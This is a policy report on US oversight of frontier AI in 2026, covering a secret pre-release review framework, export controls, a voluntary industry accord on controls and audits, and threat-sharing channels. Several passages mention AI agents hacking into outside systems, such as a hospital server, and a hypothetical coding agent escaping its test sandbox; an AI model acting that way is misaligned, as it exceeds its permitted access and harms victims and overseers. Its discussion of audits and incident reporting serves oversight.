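| What officials had learned | Apparently of a jailbreak, from Amazon | The release plans and capabilities, from OpenAI |
| Who had access during the restriction | At first nobody, then trusted partners for Mythos 5 | A small group of trusted partners |
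| How long it lasted | 18 days, until Commerce lifted the controls | 12 days, until the reported clearance |

Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the second case settled whether the government was singling out Anthropic. The case showed at least that officials would also intervene with a company they had no comparable feud with, though they used a much gentler method.

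Less is public about later releases. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the main evidence, a list of withheld records that the government produced in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. The list includes 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, each identifying trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. It does not name the companies or the models, but it shows that officials were still clearing early users more than two months after the GPT-5.6 launch, and that they did more than receive a list of names.

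Later in September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI did, though it later dropped the request. Anthropic has since expanded Project Glasswing into three tiers of access, through which security teams can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. At least one company therefore now routinely limits access to its strongest models. But the public cannot tell whether the government asked for any particular limit, or whether any developer released a covered model without taking part in the framework.

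### The unpublished framework

The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. On 3 August the White House announced that it was complete but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). According to Protect Democracy, an official told reporters that the framework was not classified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and declined to describe it.

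The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. These included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026). Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft and some smaller firms also took part. Companies that weren't invited did not learn the terms, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that these firms might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about.

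Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

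The exclusion of open models leaves a large gap, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials were considering whether to include them. It also reports that people justified the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

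Chilson's distinction is sensible. A company that knew the exact test questions could train a model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn what American agencies fear most. Neither danger is a reason for officials to hide how they choose trusted partners, how a company can challenge a decision or what happens after 30 days.

Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to the administration on 3 August, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The Center for American Progress describes a senators' letter that sought critical information about the framework. On 7 August Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the terms of participation and the legal authority, and on 1 September it sued.

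The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release any of the other 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. The refusal still stood in early November.

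The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In August, an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. In October, the government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, but they have not explained the change.

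The government identified only one record relevant to its legal authority, a 24 May draft of the executive order that includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It withheld that record as well, so outsiders cannot examine the government's view of its powers.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner makes the fullest case for calling this de facto licensing. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. The administration removed one company's models, another company then limited its launch, and officials decided when that limit would end. In his view, the export controls are an implicit threat behind every later request. They also leave room for favouritism. A president could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model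 and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release to help a competitor.

Conner (2026) wrote again in October, stressing in *The Many Open Questions* how much remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

People who usually want less regulation have made similar arguments. A writer in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the order would lead to involuntary preapproval when Trump signed it, and saw the events of June as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under Biden. Agreement across the political spectrum makes the argument harder to dismiss as partisan. But both sides also have their own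 reasons to use the word "licensing", since Conner wants Congress to take control and Thierer wants government to do less.

The administration's answer is in the order itself, which makes participation voluntary, sets a time limit on the review and disclaims any permit requirement in section 3(c). Trump also wrote there that his administration refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a measure to advance innovation and strengthen cybersecurity.

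Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the no-licensing clause. They do not legally contradict it, because the clause covers only what section 3 authorises and Commerce acted under a different power, but within ten days the clause had lost most of its value as an assurance to companies.

*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not lawfully require permits for AI models without an existing statute that supports them or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. The order cites no such statute, so a company that refused to join the framework would have a good legal position.

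That position may be worth little in practice. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a company could win its case after the model had lost much of its commercial value. The company would also have to consider what else the government could do to it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions who said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

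Companies may also join because they expect to benefit. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* suggests that leading developers gain from a system in which they help write the rules and choose who gets early access, while smaller firms struggle to catch up. On this view, the arrangement is more like a partnership against competitors than a regulator controlling an industry. However, Altman's displeasure over GPT-5.6 suggests that at least one leading company saw little benefit in it at the time.

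The launch of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing well, since OpenAI waited for clearance that no law required. The Anthropic case fits less well because Commerce imposed a formal licence requirement after the release, and Anthropic is not known to have refused a request about Fable 5 beforehand. The case shows that the government could punish a company that declined to cooperate, but not that it did. There is too little evidence from August onwards to tell whether approval became routine. The 28 messages concern early access, and a government that approves early users does not necessarily decide when the public gets a model.

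### How far voluntary testing led to the controls

Voluntary testing does not seem to have caused the export controls. Commerce sent its letter ten days after Trump signed the order, when the classified tests and the framework did not yet exist. CAISI had a testing agreement with Anthropic and belongs to the same department as the export bureau, so its findings could have reached the officials who wrote the letter. But no public evidence connects a CAISI test to the decision, and a report from Amazon would have been enough to prompt it.

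Commerce relied on export powers that did not depend on the June order, and it could have sent the same letter even if no company had ever agreed to a government test. The government's reading of those powers was new, however. Protect Democracy alleges that nobody had used them before to control access to an AI model.

Voluntary cooperation had more influence on the events around the controls. Anthropic's own announcement of Mythos alerted officials to the danger and prompted work on the order. When Commerce began to relax the controls, it gave access first to "trusted partners", a term from section 3 of the order. The idea probably came from the companies' own voluntary access schemes.

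The export controls probably made voluntary requests harder to refuse. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable to the public, and its executives very likely took that example into account. OpenAI has not said publicly that it agreed because it feared export controls. It had shown officials its plans as part of what it called "ongoing engagement" with the government, which gave them the chance to ask for a delay.

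These events have not yet produced a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested in July that Congress might consider requiring tests before release, and might examine how the action against Anthropic affected companies' compliance. Conner wants a law that would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

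## The September 2026 White House accord on internal controls and outside audits

The June order covered what the government could learn about a frontier model before its release. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a one-page agreement on how the companies should check their own models. It is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to put controls on its models, have its own staff monitor them, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. The agreement is voluntary and has no penalties.

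### The signatories and their four promises

The executives agreed to the accord over lunch at the White House, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the signatories alongside Trump were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also attended, but Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that neither company signed. Both companies had joined the 2023 pledges.

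The four promises are short and leave a lot open:

| Step | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | "Robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Which areas the controls must cover and how strict they must be |
| Internal monitoring | Staff with enough authority to watch over the models and deal with the risks they find | Whether those staff can delay a release |
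| Outside audit | An "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what counts as independent and what the auditor may see |
| Board committee | A committee of directors to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports, and what follows a bad one |

Suppose a company has a control that keeps its coding agents off the internet during tests. The internal team reviews records of the agents' activity and finds that one of them reached the internet. Engineers repair the control. Later, the outside auditor tests it and checks whether the internal team noticed other failures and acted on them. The team's and the auditor's reports both go to the committee of directors, who can ask management why the control failed.

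Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers set up controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm gives its opinion and a board committee reads the reports. But accountants measure a company against rules that others wrote, whereas under the accord each company sets the standards for its own controls. An auditor could therefore confirm that a weak control works as described. A clean report would show that the company did what it said it would do, but not that the model was safe.

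The Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. The outside audit could be the biggest change, because developers have so far mostly tested their own models or chosen who else would test them. Under the accord, each company would still choose and hire its own auditor.

### Zuckerberg's part in the drafting

Zuckerberg appears to have been the accord's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang helped to win support for it among the guests. Gold, who writes for Semafor, relied on one source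 familiar with the matter and confirmation from two others.

Politico published an account later the same day, citing five people familiar with the meeting. Stan reports that they described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, though two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico. All these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets. The accounts broadly agree on who led the drafting, but they do not show which of the four steps came from Zuckerberg and which from officials.

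This was at least the third time in 2026 that Zuckerberg had reportedly been in touch with Trump or his allies before a decision on federal AI oversight. In May he was among the people Trump spoke to before cancelling the signing of the first draft of the June order. When Trump phoned him in August, Zuckerberg objected to a proposed national AI regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which cites Business Insider. He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach.

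The regulator he objected to would have resembled FINRA, the private organisation that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would have run either of the two models then under consideration (Constantin 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). But FINRA can fine and expel its members, so a regulator like it could still have bound companies more firmly than the accord does.

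### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, made the most detailed criticism of the audit promise. Her article discloses that Schellman assesses other companies' cybersecurity and sells AI audits of the type the accord calls for. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

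She gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. The accord would allow the firm to evaluate controls it had helped to design. It would also allow the scope to leave out major risks, in which case customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and a separate check on the assessors' quality. She also wants each report to state what the assessor left out. Schellman would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, so the exact qualifications she proposes deserve scrutiny. But the gap is still real, and the Federation of American Scientists, which does not sell audits, also wants a body to accredit evaluators.

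Few people have all the skills the job needs. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers work, while auditors know how to examine a company's management and evidence. Desai argues that neither background is enough by itself. She describes one attempt to combine them, a joint offering by the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

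The accord also lacks the federally certified assessors and the duty to publish test findings that OpenAI proposed in its June blueprint. The difference is not surprising, because OpenAI was asking for a law, while the accord had to satisfy six companies and the president. Still, the blueprint shows that a leading developer already considered more demanding terms workable.

The board committee may also lack independence. Directors are supposed to supervise management, but at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them. A committee there could still ask hard questions, but it would find it difficult to overrule him.

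If an audit finds a risk, the company's own staff are supposed to address it while the committee oversees the response. Desai writes that the developer must then decide whether it needs more tests, a repair or limits on release. None of the four steps includes the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks the company cannot reduce.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it could indirectly make the audit promise enforceable. A company that writes its new auditor into its framework and then drops the audit without publishing the change risks a penalty, though it can avoid this risk by leaving the auditor out of the framework.

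### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the lunch, Trump told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, among the members. Three officials are vice chairs: Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

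Ferguson's place is interesting because the FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public, which might include falsely claiming to have an independent auditor. When Trump listed the agencies that would catch misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

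At the same meeting, the Force commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study the risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last area covers the same subject as the accord, so the Force could recommend that Congress make the companies' promises compulsory, or conclude that the promises are enough.

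### The deadlines agreed in December

For two months the accord had no dates. On 3 December Clayton and his vice chairs met the six companies, together with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and they agreed on a timetable. The White House published it on X that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments:

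| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

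The timetable makes the accord easier to check, because on 1 January a reporter or a member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and it will be awkward for a company not to answer. But the only item a company has to announce is its plan for technical controls. It could hire an auditor without telling anyone, and by early December none of the six was publicly known to have chosen one. The wording on the board committee is also weaker than the rest, since a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting.

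The order of the dates limits what the first audits can achieve. Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards the auditors would apply. An auditor could usefully spend that month planning the work and objecting to vague standards. But the directors who meet by the end of January will probably have no audit of the finished standards to read, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for completing an audit.

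The parties also have not settled which "key areas" the controls must monitor, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), in which the Chinese technology news site IT之家 summarises a Semafor report. This is probably the most important gap in the timetable. Controls against hacking do not address biological weapons, and an auditor who has agreed to examine only hacking will not report on biological weapons. If the companies chose different areas, nobody could compare their audits.

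### Supporters, critics and the companies' replies

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, in which he included better safety methods.

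His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" and said that hacking incidents would become more serious as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm. He said that companies decide how much risk to take, while the American people bear the consequences.

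An audit cannot fix the problem Pascal identifies. An auditor may find that a company is cutting corners to keep up with its rivals, but the company will still face the same competition after the report. Liability would change the company's incentives by making it pay for harm to others. Courts may impose some of this liability without a new law. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over one of the hacks, and reports that Anthropic warned investors it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such lawsuits could also affect the audits. Ignoring an auditor's warning would weaken a company's position in court, which gives it a reason to act on the warning but also to keep the audit narrow.

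The executives defended the accord in different ways. Zuckerberg answered the complaint that it was too weak by calling it "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", and that developers were moving together. But OpenAI had just shown that innovation and safety can conflict, at least for a while. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model.

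Amodei came closest to agreeing with the critics. He said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to let the government block models that fail their tests, so its signature on the accord does not mean it thinks self-policing is enough.

### A first draft of a law or a way to avoid one

The accord's signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws and regulations, which is the best evidence for reading the accord as the first draft of a law. The steps would be fairly easy to codify, because a legislature could require an auditor and a board committee without deciding how a safe model behaves. Two of the six signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already asked for binding federal rules. Sponsors of a bill could point out that six leading developers had already accepted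 its main duties, much as California's legislators did with published safety frameworks.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but earlier the same day he had said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and promised that the government would not support calls for guardrails. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

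Trump also defended relying on the companies, telling reporters that the models' complexity made it "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That is an odd argument for an accord whose main novelty is an outside auditor. An audit is of little use unless outsiders can understand the model, and if they can, officials could presumably learn to do so too, as the testers in Britain and at CAISI have.

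Speaker Johnson's comments are harder to interpret. He said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". He could have meant that Congress needed new proposals. But he has great influence over which bills get a vote, and he gave these reasons for the stalled legislation on the day that a voluntary alternative, which had grown out of his own conversation with Zuckerberg, became public.

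It is plausible that the accord forestalled regulation, but this evidence does not show that it stopped a particular law. No legislator is publicly known to have cited it as a reason for dropping a bill, and Congress was at an impasse before anyone drafted it. The case is stronger that the accord replaced the administration's own plan for a national regulator, because officials were still considering that plan in early September and announced an accord with no regulator at the end of the month. But no public document shows that the accord replaced the plan, and the Force could still recommend a regulator in February.

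Demands for binding rules continued after the accord, including in Senator Maria Cantwell's principles and California's latest AI bills. The accord does not include Microsoft or Amazon, so it lacks the full industry participation that made voluntary action most effective at forestalling regulation in experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

Three days after the lunch, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already preparing for Democrats to win control of Congress in the November midterm elections. This gave them reason both to settle terms with a friendly president first and to have a moderate text ready for legislators who would probably want a law. Democrats then won sweeping victories, and the White House cancelled a technology panel that included Zuckerberg and Huang (Rowe, 2026, *White House cancels tech panel including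 Zuckerberg and Huang*).

On the evidence up to early December, the administration was using the accord as a substitute for regulation, while at least two of the companies that signed it also wanted a law. If the next Congress requires outside audits, that alone will not prove that it copied the accord, because the Illinois law, OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act all included outside audits or assessments before September. A requirement for a board committee to review the auditors' reports would be better evidence, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act contains one.

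## Sharing information on threats, vulnerabilities and incidents

Under the September accord, an auditor who finds a weakness in a company's controls reports it to that company's directors. People outside the company often need to know too, such as rivals whose models have the same weakness, officials who defend government networks, or the staff of a hospital whose server an AI agent has just broken into. American companies and agencies share such information mostly voluntarily, through channels they have built since early 2025. In 2026, several break-ins by AI agents tested whether companies would report their own failures as promptly as they report other problems.

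### Warnings, incident reports and publication

A developer that discovers a jailbreak that makes its model help with cyberattacks should warn other companies within hours or days, since their models may have the same weakness. The warning has to stay confidential, because anyone who reads it could use the jailbreak. Developers should also be able to give these warnings without being blamed. A developer that expects a fine or a lawsuit for admitting a weakness has good reason to fix its own model and tell nobody.

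An incident report comes after something has gone wrong. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's server, the hospital needs to know at once, even if the developer cannot explain what happened until weeks later. The hospital and the authorities must also know whose agent it was, so that someone can be held responsible for the damage. They may still want to keep the incident confidential until the hospital has fixed the vulnerability the agent used.

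Public disclosure can wait until then. A published account should leave out working attacks, but it has to be specific enough for researchers to spot patterns and for customers and legislators to judge the company.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against letting a confidential exchange between companies trigger a duty to report to a regulator. If companies had to notify a regulator whenever they described a weakness to their peers, they would share less. The Forum's members would be among the companies subject to this duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. But the warning is sensible, and legislators could follow it while still requiring companies to report actual break-ins.

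### Four American channels

Most organised sharing on AI security in the United States concerns threats and vulnerabilities, not incidents. These were the main channels in early December 2026:

| Channel | Members | What they share | Legal protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Weaknesses in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | The Forum's own rules on secrecy and antitrust; federal law may cover some of it | In use |
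| AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, January 2025 | Companies and agencies that work with the US cyber agency | Attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them | A 2015 federal law, while it is in force | Published guidance, with no public count of reports |
| AI information-sharing centre, proposed July 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure, led by the Department of Homeland Security | Threats to AI security | None specified | No public sign that it has opened |
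| Gold Eagle, July 2026 | Three federal departments, with unnamed infrastructure companies and open-source groups | Flaws in software that AI tools help to find | Uncertain | Taking in reports since July, with no published results |

The Forum's agreement is the most developed. The Forum spent the preceding year working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A member may tell the others about a new jailbreak, a group that is trying to steal model weights, or a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their filters or design better tests.

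After a year, the Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which had supported their efforts to improve safeguards. It had also used the material to prepare guidance on "dual-use prompts", requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update does not give the number of exchanges or describe any flaw that a member fixed, so outsiders cannot use it to verify the benefits.

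The Forum's membership also limits sharing. Meserole (2026), its executive director, listed the same six companies in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June, and none of them is xAI or a Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies first, although its 2023 founding mandate also covered sharing with governments.

The government's own channels are newer or less active. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, published its AI playbook after two exercises in 2024 in which companies and officials simulated attacks involving AI. The playbook sets out what a company should include when it reports an attack or a weakness, and what the agency will do with the report. The agency can analyse it, warn others and coordinate a response, but the playbook gives it no power to require reports.

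The agency may also have less capacity to respond than when it wrote the playbook. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, says the agency has been issuing fewer alerts and blames staff and budget cuts. Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency is not part of the Super Intelligence Force.

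The AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025, proposed a centre for exchanging warnings, modelled on those that banks and utilities have long used. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI. The centre could pass a developer's warning to thousands of hospitals and power companies that will never join the Frontier Model Forum. Without it, these organisations depend on the cyber agency and on what developers choose to tell their customers.

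### Gold Eagle

In section 2 of the June order, President Trump told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (White House, 2026). The Treasury runs it with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War, and companies take part voluntarily.

Gold Eagle deals with a problem that the Forum's agreement does not cover. AI tools can now find flaws in ordinary software much faster than people can repair them. Without coordination, ten companies might scan the same program and send its volunteer maintainers ten reports of one flaw, while a report of a worse flaw elsewhere goes unread. According to a summary of the order by the law firm A&O Shearman, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs.

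According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the platform gathers AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE, a website where people who find a software flaw can work privately with the company that must fix it. VINCE has been run since 2020 by a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Private companies have some reason to trust the centre with sensitive information because it cannot normally compete with them.

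K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's website may not count as sharing with the federal government, in which case the main statutory protections might not apply. Outside researchers who report flaws have even less protection. They rely on a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, which any administration can change and which does not prevent private lawsuits.

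At the launch, the White House announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. According to the same article, Anthropic was expected to take part. A month later, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

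That could be quite valuable, but it would not help with incidents caused by AI agents. If an agent breaks into a company's network through an unknown flaw, Gold Eagle can help get the flaw fixed, but it has no announced role in making the agent's developer tell the victim.

### A legal shield with an expiry date

American companies rely most on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for protection when they share threat information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, a company that shares this information in the way the Act allows is protected from antitrust claims and other liability for doing so, and the public cannot obtain the information through federal or state disclosure laws. The company must remove personal information before sharing.

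The Act was due to expire at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed for six weeks that autumn and for another three days from 31 January 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A temporary funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

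The dispute over renewing the law has little to do with AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, wants a ten-year extension and accuses Paul of blocking it.

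Businesses also want the ten-year extension. Banks and utilities were among the 35 industry groups that asked Congress in November to put it in the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The groups cited threats from AI, according to Geller (2026) in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

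It is hard to tell how much the lapses have mattered. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He and two co-authors had earlier argued in *America's AI cyber defense gap needs Congress to act* that repeated short extensions undermine the certainty companies need. Both can be true, because companies that already exchange warnings every day are unlikely to stop for six weeks when they expect Congress to restore the law, but a company deciding whether to join has a reason to wait.

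The Act also fits AI imperfectly because Congress wrote it for conventional cyber threats, years before rivals copying a model through distillation became a concern. Daniel thinks a lawyer could make a good case that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would add distillation attacks. A report that a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be harder to fit, because it may not concern a cyber threat.

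On 20 November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported experts' concerns about AI and cybersecurity. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts considered uncertainty about liability a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. Long-term protection was one of the office's 16 policy options.

### Antitrust law and the proposed slowdown

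Competing companies also have to consider antitrust law. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Exchanging jailbreaks would probably pass that test easily. Agreeing to delay a new model would be riskier, because it would give customers less than competition would.

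On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for the sake of safety. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, though Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

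Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the public exchange amounted to an agreement to slow down, and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies called on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

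Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The suit still threatens voluntary safety work. If the plaintiffs won, companies could lobby together for a law that slowed everyone down, but could not agree on the same restraint themselves.

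The suit does not challenge the exchange of threat information, and the Forum's narrow categories and limits on use help keep that exchange separate from the conduct at issue. The separation is less clear for information about dangerous capabilities, because a company that warns its rivals what an unreleased model can do may also reveal something about its next product. Lawyers who have read the complaint may well advise companies to share less of this information.

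There are several proposals to reduce the uncertainty:

- Lawfare, a legal policy publication, carried a proposal for Congress to create a safe harbour for safety cooperation, perhaps modelled on the 2015 Act. Alternatively, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could announce that they will judge safety research in good faith by the rule of reason.
- The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the two agencies in May for clear safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies had begun collecting comments in February on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors.
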